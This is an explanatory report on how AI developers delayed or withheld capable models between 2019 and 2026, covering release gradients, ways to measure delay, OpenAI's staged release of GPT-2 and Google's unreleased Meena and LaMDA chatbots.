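# When AI developers delayed or withheld capable models, 2019 to 2026

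## What it means to withhold a model, and how to tell whether it held

In artificial intelligence, withholding means that a developer has a working model, or a working function of a model, and does not release it to the public. The practice was first widely debated in 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages instead of all at once. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public at all. Between those dates, developers held back chatbots, image generators, voice cloners and video tools. Judging any of these decisions requires knowing what the developer held back and from whom, which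 depends on how a model reaches people.

### How a finished model reaches people

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) points out that the file is both information that people can copy and share and a tool they can use. A developer can therefore release the file, or keep it and let people use the model. Shevlane compares the second option to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

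A developer that lets people use a model without releasing its weights usually does so through a hosted product or an API. A hosted product is a website or app where users type to a model running on the developer's servers. An API is a paid connection through which other companies' software sends requests to those servers. Either way, the developer can monitor how people use the model, cut off a customer, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. It loses these abilities once anyone can download the weights, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible.

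The developer must also decide who can use the model. Under general availability, anyone who accepts the terms, and pays where required, can use it. Under gated access, the developer approves each user or organisation, but unapproved people can still gain access. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that approved users can share screens and passwords, and can pass on the weights if they have them.

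Solaiman's paper is the standard classification of these options. It sets out six levels, from closed to open, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example in Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and selected samples | Gopher (DeepMind), Imagen (Google) |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time between them | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
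| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Access at the middle levels can be gated or public, but a fully open system cannot have a gate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses the same gradient to argue that "open or closed" is a false choice, and places what people loosely call open source on the last two levels.

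The gradient works for classifying launches, but it cannot show how long a model stayed closed, which is a drawback for a study of delay. Five of its six levels are states that a model can be in, whereas staged release is a schedule that takes a model through several of those states. Solaiman also classifies each system by how its developer first released it, so GPT-2 stays under "staged" although anyone can now download it.

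Publishing a model's weights also doesn't mean that everyone can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release (what the developer makes available) from access (who can use it in practice). They estimate that running even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. According to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for its model Kimi K3. A small hospital gains little when such weights are published unless someone else hosts the model.

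API access is now the most common form. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in that class. Stanford HAI cautions that the underlying list, which the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, is not a census. Both organisations also have an "unreleased" class. Epoch AI defines it as models that the public has no way to use, and Stanford HAI includes models open only to the developer or to select partners. The label can therefore cover both models that selected companies use every day and models that nobody outside the developer has used.

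### Five acts that are easily confused

Newspapers tend to say that a company "held back" a model, and the phrase covers at least five different acts.

A developer may never release a system, publishing only a paper or a few samples and giving outsiders no access to it. A judgment that a system was never released is provisional, because the developer may release an equivalent years later under another name.

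Delay is the simpler case, in which a developer finishes a system but releases it to the public later. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Nearly every such case raises the question of how much of that time the developer spent waiting and how much it spent still building the system.

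In a staged release, the developer releases a smaller or less capable version on the first day and larger or more capable ones later, and is supposed to study misuse in between. Commey counts 264 days from the announcement of GPT-2 to the publication of the largest version's weights.

A developer can also release a model and leave out a function, but users may be able to restore the function if they have the model file. Shevlane gives two examples. Google's Vision API could recognise only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use even that. The model stayed on Google's servers, so users had no copy they could change to recognise other faces. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text without that code, but they could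 find a replacement online and have the whole chatbot.

The last act, rollback, comes after the public has had the model or feature. Meta withdrew the demo of its science model Galactica within three days. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe other measures, such as blocking particular users, capping how often people can call the model, filtering or disabling features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They regard these restrictions as largely unenforceable once the weights are public. They also explain that developers hesitate because customers may have come to depend on the model, the company risks its reputation, its income and perhaps a lawsuit, and a less scrupulous rival may take the business. A developer that delays a launch does not yet have customers who depend on the model.

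One launch can involve more than one of these acts. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened hosted access the same day and published the weights eleven days later. The launch counts as a delay of the weights but not of the model's use.

### Motives, and what would reveal them

Developers have at least eight reasons to hold a model back. They may fear that other people will use it for fraud, disinformation or attacks. They may distrust the model's behaviour because it invents facts, insults users or acts outside its instructions. They may worry that a launch will start a race in which rivals release products with less care. They may want to avoid bad publicity. They may also be concerned about legal exposure, and Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent and privacy among the grounds for keeping back training data and documentation. Regulation can force a wait. Commey notes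 that in China, public-facing services able to shape opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. Finally, the model may cost too much to run for millions of people, or the product may not be good enough.

These reasons often overlap. OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API with an approval process, which Shevlane attributes partly to commerce and partly to concern about mass-produced disinformation. Competition is also a factor. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their largest models internal because they are uneconomical to serve and rivals could distil them by training cheaper models on their output. The companies would then sell their own distilled versions, a policy that outsiders could mistake for caution.

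Statements made at the time can help separate one motive from another because nobody can adjust them afterwards, but a press release about safety is easy to write. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the older idea of a costly signal to AI: a statement or action is better evidence of intent when the sender would lose something by backing down. A developer that publicly promises to wait until a model passes a named test has made it harder for itself to release the model early. One that turns away paying customers is giving up money. But a company without enough chips to serve those customers gives up nothing by refusing them, so the size of the sacrifice needs checking before it is taken as proof. CSET cautions that companies may not weigh such losses the way governments do.

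Later interviews can be franker because the product is out and the argument is over, but the people interviewed have careers to defend and imperfect memories. Leaked documents and court exhibits are the best evidence of what a company discussed, because they record what managers told each other when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. However, these records are incomplete, and whoever leaked the documents chose which parts to release.

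Launching soon after a rival does not show that a developer's stated fear of danger was a pretext, although observers usually conclude this when a company cites danger for a year and then launches three weeks after a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that standard, a developer who sincerely feared misuse has less reason to wait once the public can get the same capabilities elsewhere. A developer who feared starting a race also has less reason to wait, because the race has already started, and so does one who feared embarrassment, because the rival has already faced the first criticism.

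On its own, a sudden launch is therefore weak evidence against a stated fear of misuse. The details of the launch are better evidence. A rival's launch does not make a model cheaper to run or more accurate, so a developer that was waiting on cost or quality should keep waiting, or release a smaller or visibly unfinished product. A developer held up by regulators should launch when the permit arrives, and at different times in different countries. If a developer did fear misuse, one would expect the late release to include safeguards built in the meantime, such as filters, account checks or limits on access. If the developer had called the system dangerous regardless of what others did, a launch without any such safeguards is hard to reconcile with the original reason.

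### Matching time and holding time

Two measures make the cases comparable, both counted in days from the announcement of a withheld system. Matching time is the number of days until a rival first offers a comparable system to the public. Holding time is the number of days until the developer makes the system or an equivalent generally available.

In an invented example, a company called Alder announces a voice model on 1 March 2025 and gives it to ten partners. Its rival Birch opens a comparable model to everyone on 15 May, and Alder opens its own on 28 June. The matching time is 75 days and the holding time 119, so Alder held its model for 44 days after the public could get the same thing elsewhere. If Alder had launched on 20 April, the holding time would have been 50 days, and Alder would have released before any rival did. If Birch had instead been selling its model since 10 February,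 the matching time would be minus 19 days. Alder's restraint might have spared it some trouble, but would never have kept the capability from the public. If Alder had released nothing by the end of the year, its holding time would have no final value and could be recorded only as "at least 305 days".

The gap between the withheld model and a comparable one is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide which models are comparable and which dates to use. Comparability depends on the purpose. Commey observes that one model can replace another for finding software flaws without replacing it for carrying out an intrusion. Epoch AI's database has a single date field that may hold a model's publication, announcement or release date, which is good enough for plotting long trends but not for measuring a gap of weeks. Commey recommends recording when each model is announced, when hosted access becomes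 available, when its weights become available, and when a given group actually puts it to use.

The effect of withholding a model also depends on who is left waiting for a substitute. Commey models this by giving each group a rate λ at which it finds one, whether by building, stealing, distilling or buying it. If the waiting time is exponentially distributed, the chance that a group has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). A public release at that time therefore adds the chance that the group still has no substitute, e^(−λt), times the model's usefulness to that group. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, about 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders, so withholding would have kept a larger share of defenders waiting. Under restriction, adversaries have the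 capability for longer than defenders, on average, exactly when their λ is higher.

These rates are illustrative, as Commey says, and the result does not justify releasing everything. Opportunistic misusers, who would not steal or build a model, have a λ near zero, so a release gives them almost its full value. Withholding works best against this group, and the matching time is a fair estimate of when it stopped working, provided that the rival's safeguards are no stricter. For a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, the matching time is closer to an upper limit. A developer may also give selected defenders an early copy, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A long holding time then achieves little for security if the defenders have not patched anything, and Commey adds a stricter condition for such cases: the defenders must have their protection in place before adversaries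 find a substitute and before the public release.

### What the dates cannot show

Both counts start with an announcement, but some systems are never announced. At the closed end of Solaiman's gradient, only a select group inside the company knows that the system exists. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a model may only ever be used inside the company that made it, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before their public release. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release.

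Outsiders can say little about unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds it unclear whether they undergo the same testing as public models, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the abilities of the most advanced ones may be especially hard to assess. This lack of information probably skews the record, because companies have more reason to disclose that they held a model back out of caution than that they shelved a mediocre product. Safety therefore likely explains a smaller share of all withheld models than of the known cases.

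The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had not waited. If no wave of fraud followed a late release, the delay may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. The delay can also affect when a rival launches. Competitors learn from an announcement that such a model can be built, which may speed them up, but they face less commercial pressure while no product is on sale, which may slow them down. Commey lists the time that sophisticated actors need to find an adequate substitute as one of the quantities that remain unmeasured, and a rival's launch date does not measure it. In the invented case, Alder and its partners had the only such model for 75 days, but the dates do not show how soon Birch would have followed if Alder had opened its model to everyone on 1 March.

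## GPT-2's staged release, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI, then a research laboratory that had begun as a non-profit, trained it on eight million web pages only to predict the next word. Given a few lines of text, the model could continue them for a page or more. In the best-known sample, OpenAI's researchers supplied two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model produced a news story that included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz.

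OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or the singer Miley Cyrus, about half of the samples were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. It could also summarise, translate and answer questions without training for those tasks, although specialised systems were still much better.

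Researchers at the time normally posted a model's weights online along with the paper. OpenAI published the paper, code for generating text and the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters. (OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.) It held back the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and automate spam.

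OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but argued that its release strategy would limit how many did so at first and leave time for a debate. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### What OpenAI's staff said later

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, gives the fullest account of the decision. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered colleagues telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, he generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He shared the results with colleagues without picking out the best ones, and they became more worried.

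Cameron also gave two reasons that had less to do with GPT-2 itself. First, he said withholding the model would be "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to improve quickly, and thought researchers needed to get used to publishing more cautiously before the models became dangerous. Second, OpenAI's staff expected Google to release a similar system in the ordinary way, and wanted to frame the discussion first. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system, Transformer-XL.

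These accounts are from memory, and OpenAI's staff had a decision to defend. But an employee who only wanted to defend it is unlikely to have volunteered that it was partly symbolic, since critics were saying nearly the same thing. OpenAI probably did fear misuse, and probably also chose GPT-2 as a convenient model for trying out a new practice.

### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human work that took, how soon others would replicate the model, what misuse it had seen and how much legitimate demand there was. It judged that many groups could already train something as good as the May model. It gave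 selected partners early access to the larger models, and was waiting for research on bias, detection and misuse before publishing them.

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 and had four research partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It planned to publish the full model "in a few months", unless malicious use of the August model or a partner's findings changed its mind.

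OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. It acknowledged that other developers had published larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its staged release plan to give the field a complete test case. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

### What the studies found

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether readers believed the text. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show readers, in imitation of a disinformation campaign. The study therefore measured what a propagandist could do with GPT-2, and unfiltered output would presumably have seemed less credible. When OpenAI released a language model in August,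 it said that results like these had made it more cautious about such releases.

For the November release, the Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The averages were 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model, so most of the measured gain came with the August version. OpenAI treated the small final increase of 0.19 as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a model's usefulness to a spammer depends on more than how credible readers find its text. A larger model might also need fewer attempts to produce a usable page, and the scores would not reflect this if readers saw only selected samples.

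The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a smaller body of writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each position. Automated detectors had low accuracy on this text, although they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that an extremist group could adapt the model, but did not establish whether any group wanted to. OpenAI could do nothing about this kind of misuse after releasing the model.

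The third subject was detection. OpenAI trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The resulting detector caught about 95% of the machine-written text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose a website checks 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 posts by people, so people wrote about five in six of the posts it flags. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that the detector's accuracy depended on how the text was generated and fell when the model had been fine-tuned. It concluded that a website would need human judgment and information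 about an account as well as a text detector.

OpenAI also watched for actual misuse. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat. The finding has limited value because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies and had not yet released the best model. The team doing this work was also small. In April, one of Cameron's colleagues had warned him that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

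Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, later wrote that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The nine months of staged release were long enough for a survey, a fine-tuning experiment and a first detector. None of the results stopped a release, and OpenAI had not said in advance what credibility score or detection rate would stop one.

### How others caught up

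GPT-2 was hard to contain because little about it was secret. The method was published, the training data came from public web pages, and the main obstacle to replicating it was the cost of computing. Shevlane puts that cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Salesforce researchers estimated $250,000, while a student who had replicated the model thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

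Google gave several of the replicators free computing. It rents out its own AI chips, called TPUs, and code for training a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who received the computing, said Google helped because researchers who built on the first public versions of GPT-2 would find it easiest to rent TPUs if those versions ran on them. In August, NVIDIA, which sells competing chips, published code for training an even larger model, Megatron, on its own hardware. Both companies had a commercial reason to help researchers even as OpenAI was asking them to hold back.

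The first serious rival was Grover, which a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built between April and late May. It generated fake news articles from a headline and a web address. In tests, people found its propaganda more trustworthy than that of human writers. The team published the smaller generators, the training code and detectors of every size. It sent the largest generator to researchers who asked by email, whom the lead author, Rowan Zellers, vetted mostly by searching for their names on Google.

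In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. He had spent about 200 hours and used around $43,000 worth of computing. Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, called him the next day and described how propagandists might use it, which moved him but did not change his plan. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers would one day build something dangerous, and that by then they should be used to letting a colleague take time before publishing. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model to himself. His model later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

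On 22 August, Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online, two days after OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet released a model of that size. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply. Google's staff, who did not want another story like Leahy's, had asked them to release it quietly. In September, Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of the text, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, and CTRL removed much of that difficulty.

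| Date in 2019 | Developer | What anyone could download |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI | GPT-2, 355 million |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute | Smaller Grover generators and training code |
| 20 August | OpenAI | GPT-2, 774 million |
| August | NVIDIA | Training code for Megatron, but no weights |
| 22 August | Two Brown University students | Copy of GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
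| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion |
| September | University of Washington and Allen Institute | Largest Grover generator |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |

Counting from the February announcement, the matching time is 189 days, ending with the Brown release, and the holding time is 264 days. OpenAI held the full model for 75 days after the public could download a close equivalent. The Brown copy predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 on most tests, but better than the August version. Salesforce's September model was at least as large as the original. If a match must be that large, the matching time is 199 to 228 days, depending on the day in September. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait between four and seven months for a comparable model. The lower figure fits the date of Grover, whose largest version such a person might have obtained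 by emailing a plausible request. OpenAI's conversations with the replicators show that the wait was even shorter for a group able to train its own model.

Other developers did delay or withhold models. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its own text generator, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk of fake news. NVIDIA withheld Megatron's weights, according to Cameron, to avoid bad publicity. After the full GPT-2 was out, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters, but did not publish it. Cameron attributed that decision, too, to worries about generated text.

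Most of those who waited were companies. Shevlane's explanation is that companies review their researchers' papers before publication, can forbid a release, and employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about releases. Universities have little of this, and their researchers build their careers on publishing. Salesforce was an exception among companies. It published CTRL after discussing it with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other organisations. Even the companies that cooperated did not necessarily accept OpenAI's view of the danger. Some were being courteous and others were avoiding controversy, and neither motive would have delayed them for long if they had had a product to sell.

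### The dispute over publicity and research

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. GPT-2 had lowered the best prediction error on a standard test that uses Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 17.5, and one researcher joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 apparently made a model dangerous. Another was puzzled by the decision because the work was mainstream, so holding it back would achieve little. Journalists had also tried the model before other scientists could, which added to the suspicion.

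Shevlane thinks that OpenAI could hardly have avoided being accused of seeking attention. Academic researchers already resented the publicity company labs got for similar papers. To justify withholding the model, OpenAI had to say that it could do something new, which in science is also a claim for credit. According to Cameron, OpenAI answered that it had expected a bad reception and wanted to change what people thought normal. He was pleased that it had made "a loud enough noise" for the press to start asking about the harms of AI. The critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention, though seemingly for a cause at least as much as for itself. The decision is weak evidence either way as a costly signal, because researchers gave models of this kind away and OpenAI lost no sales by withholding this one, though it did lose goodwill among its peers.

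The complaint that the restrictions hindered research had more substance. Zellers thought withholding the model was the greatest danger, because defenders could not prepare for something they could not study. He recalled that when his university sought access, OpenAI offered a smaller version through a demonstration page, without the weights or any control over how the model picked its words. His team needed that control because OpenAI's simple method leaves a statistical trace that is easy to detect, and a real adversary would use a better method. The team built Grover instead. The students at Brown had also wanted to study GPT-2 and had not got access, so the restrictions gave some researchers a reason to build the copies that OpenAI was trying to delay.

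OpenAI supported some research by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each version and setting, and by giving its partners either the model or a secure connection to it. Another member of its policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, argued that AI researchers could help with detection but knew nothing about how someone might use a model to bring down a government in East Africa. For that, Robin argued, OpenAI needed experts on disinformation. Robin's point about expertise is fair, but it does not explain why OpenAI had only four partner groups. Shevlane agrees that the scheme was too small, but doubts that open access would have produced good defences. A detector helps only if websites run it and readers care about the result, and studying a model does not always reveal how to prevent its misuse.

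*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board, instead of the developer, choose who gets early access in a staged release. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2 (2019)*, which appeared the day after the announcement, argued for release without claiming to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers disagreed about whether laboratories should check papers for possible misuse before publishing them.

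Many of the researchers Shevlane interviewed objected to the idea that scientists should manage the effects of their work at all. The most senior researcher at a large company laboratory could not imagine a model that was harmful on balance, because he thought of models as knowledge and of knowledge as beneficial. Shevlane counts a model as a tool as well as information, and adds that its makers usually do not understand what goes on inside it. Other interviewees accepted that a model could do harm but thought governments should prevent it, or said that someone else would build the model if they did not. Salesforce's researchers made a version of this argument in a paper that accompanied CTRL. They wrote that a model's effects depend on the many people who adapt it later and that scientists could not be expected to restrain themselves. Shevlane thinks it is arguably circular for scientists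 to justify a release by saying that they cannot hold back.

### From delay to an API

OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Robin said the company learned from the release, since it had worried about surveillance and had not foreseen how many people would use CLIP to steer image generators. By then, OpenAI had already changed its approach for its main language models.

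When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it gave approved users access through an API instead of releasing progressively larger models, as it had with GPT-2. It kept the weights and set no date for releasing them. This arrangement addressed two problems from 2019. Outside researchers could study the model without receiving the weights, and OpenAI could monitor requests for misuse itself instead of inferring misuse from online discussions. GPT-3 was also harder to replicate than GPT-2. It took at least ten times as much compute to train, which put it beyond students with a grant of free TPU time, although other developers eventually built comparable models.

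The move to an API also made OpenAI's motives harder to judge. Withholding GPT-2's weights had brought in no money, but the API had paying customers, who would have had less reason to pay if they could have downloaded GPT-3.

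## Google's unreleased chatbots, from Meena to Bard, 2020 to 2023

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, the same year OpenAI began giving approved users access to GPT-3. It announced a stronger successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Former employees have mostly attributed the delay to caution or worry about the company's income. Another possible reason is that Google's chatbots still got many facts wrong in its own tests, and such errors matter more to a search company than to a start-up.

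### Meena

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes it as a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To test it, the researchers asked crowdworkers to chat with it about anything they liked and mark whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They measured specificity because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" makes sense 70% of the time.

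The average of the two marks was 79% for Meena, 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots. In one conversation, Meena said that a cow had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard and that horses go to "Hayvard". The test conversations were short and sociable, so the scores showed little about how well Meena handled difficult factual questions.

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 28 January 2020) said that Google was not releasing a demo for the time being because of challenges with safety and bias. It added that Google might make the trained model available in the coming months to help researchers.

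Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, reports that the Meena team proposed at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had chosen for GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. Some employees also worried about a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

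### How good LaMDA was

Noam Shazeer joined the project. He had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Google announced it at its annual conference on 18 May 2021, where its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations. In one, the model answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and complained of being under-appreciated (The Next Web, 2021). The accompanying post, *LaMDA*, described minimising risks such as bias, hateful speech and misleading information as Google's highest priority, and did not offer anyone access to the model.

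The test results followed in January 2022. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a model with up to 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and three measures of its performance:

- Quality is the average of three scores: the shares of replies that crowdworkers found sensible, specific and interesting.
- Safety is the share of replies that broke none of a list of rules, for example against harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and at least two had to clear it on every rule.
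- Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the outside world that authoritative sources supported.

To produce a reply, LaMDA wrote several candidates, predicted how people would rate each one, and discarded those with a low predicted safety score. It then ranked the rest, giving sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interestingness. It could also check the winning draft with a search system, a calculator or a translator and rewrite it. When a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first wrote that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was ending when she held her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement and a link to a source.

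The team obtained these gains by fine-tuning the largest model on examples that crowdworkers had rated or corrected:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% |

LaMDA conversed about as well as a person. Adiwardana and colleagues had earlier given the same test conversations to people, whose replies were rated sensible 94% of the time and specific 69% of the time. The comparison is approximate because different crowdworkers rated LaMDA's replies and the human ones.

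Thoppilan and colleagues judged that LaMDA was still far behind crowdworkers on safety and groundedness. The crowdworkers could use search tools and had instructions to reply safely and accurately, but the researchers thought they might still be a weak standard because they had little training and no incentive to write good answers. About 27% of LaMDA's factual replies had no support in a known source. About 5% of its replies broke a safety rule, although people were trying to provoke it in that test, so ordinary users would presumably have seen fewer violations. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly denied that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then claimed a few lines later that he had brought back moon rock.

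Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA a recipe for eventually building production-ready versions. More than a quarter of its factual replies were unsupported, so it was clearly not ready to replace search. Its developers had also requested a public demo and access for outside researchers. The unsupported replies were a weaker reason to refuse those requests, since OpenAI had published GPT-2 despite its factual errors.

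### Limited tests in 2022

Google came closer to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer on the project, told the Journal that the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference that May. He said it decided against this after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with the model, so he is not a neutral source on his role in the decision.

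In August 2022, Google opened AI Test Kitchen, an app that let people who had signed up try LaMDA, but only on a few set tasks, such as a conversation restricted to the topic of dogs. Google was also reluctant to release its image generator, Imagen.

In September 2022, DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought, described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow could also use Google Search. The model wrote a query, a program ran it and added extracts from the results to the conversation, and the model then wrote its answer. DeepMind planned a private test but never released Sparrow as a product.

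### Why Google waited

From 2020 onwards, Google publicly cited safety and fairness as its reasons, and its executives gave the same reasons when they turned the researchers down. This consistency is some evidence that they meant it, since Google took this position almost three years before ChatGPT's release, when it did not yet have a delay to explain. But such principles are broad enough to justify many decisions. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

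It is also unclear how much the reviews determined the outcome. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, cites two employees who said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside a few areas. If that was already true in 2020, senior managers chose to refuse a release and cited the principles, rather than simply enforcing a failed review.

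Managers spoke more openly about reputation to their own staff. At a meeting in early December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA (Newsio, 2022, carrying a CNBC report). Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively. He also said the technology was not ready for a broad release because the models made things up, joking that if they were unsure of an answer, they might name the elephant as the animal that lays the largest eggs.

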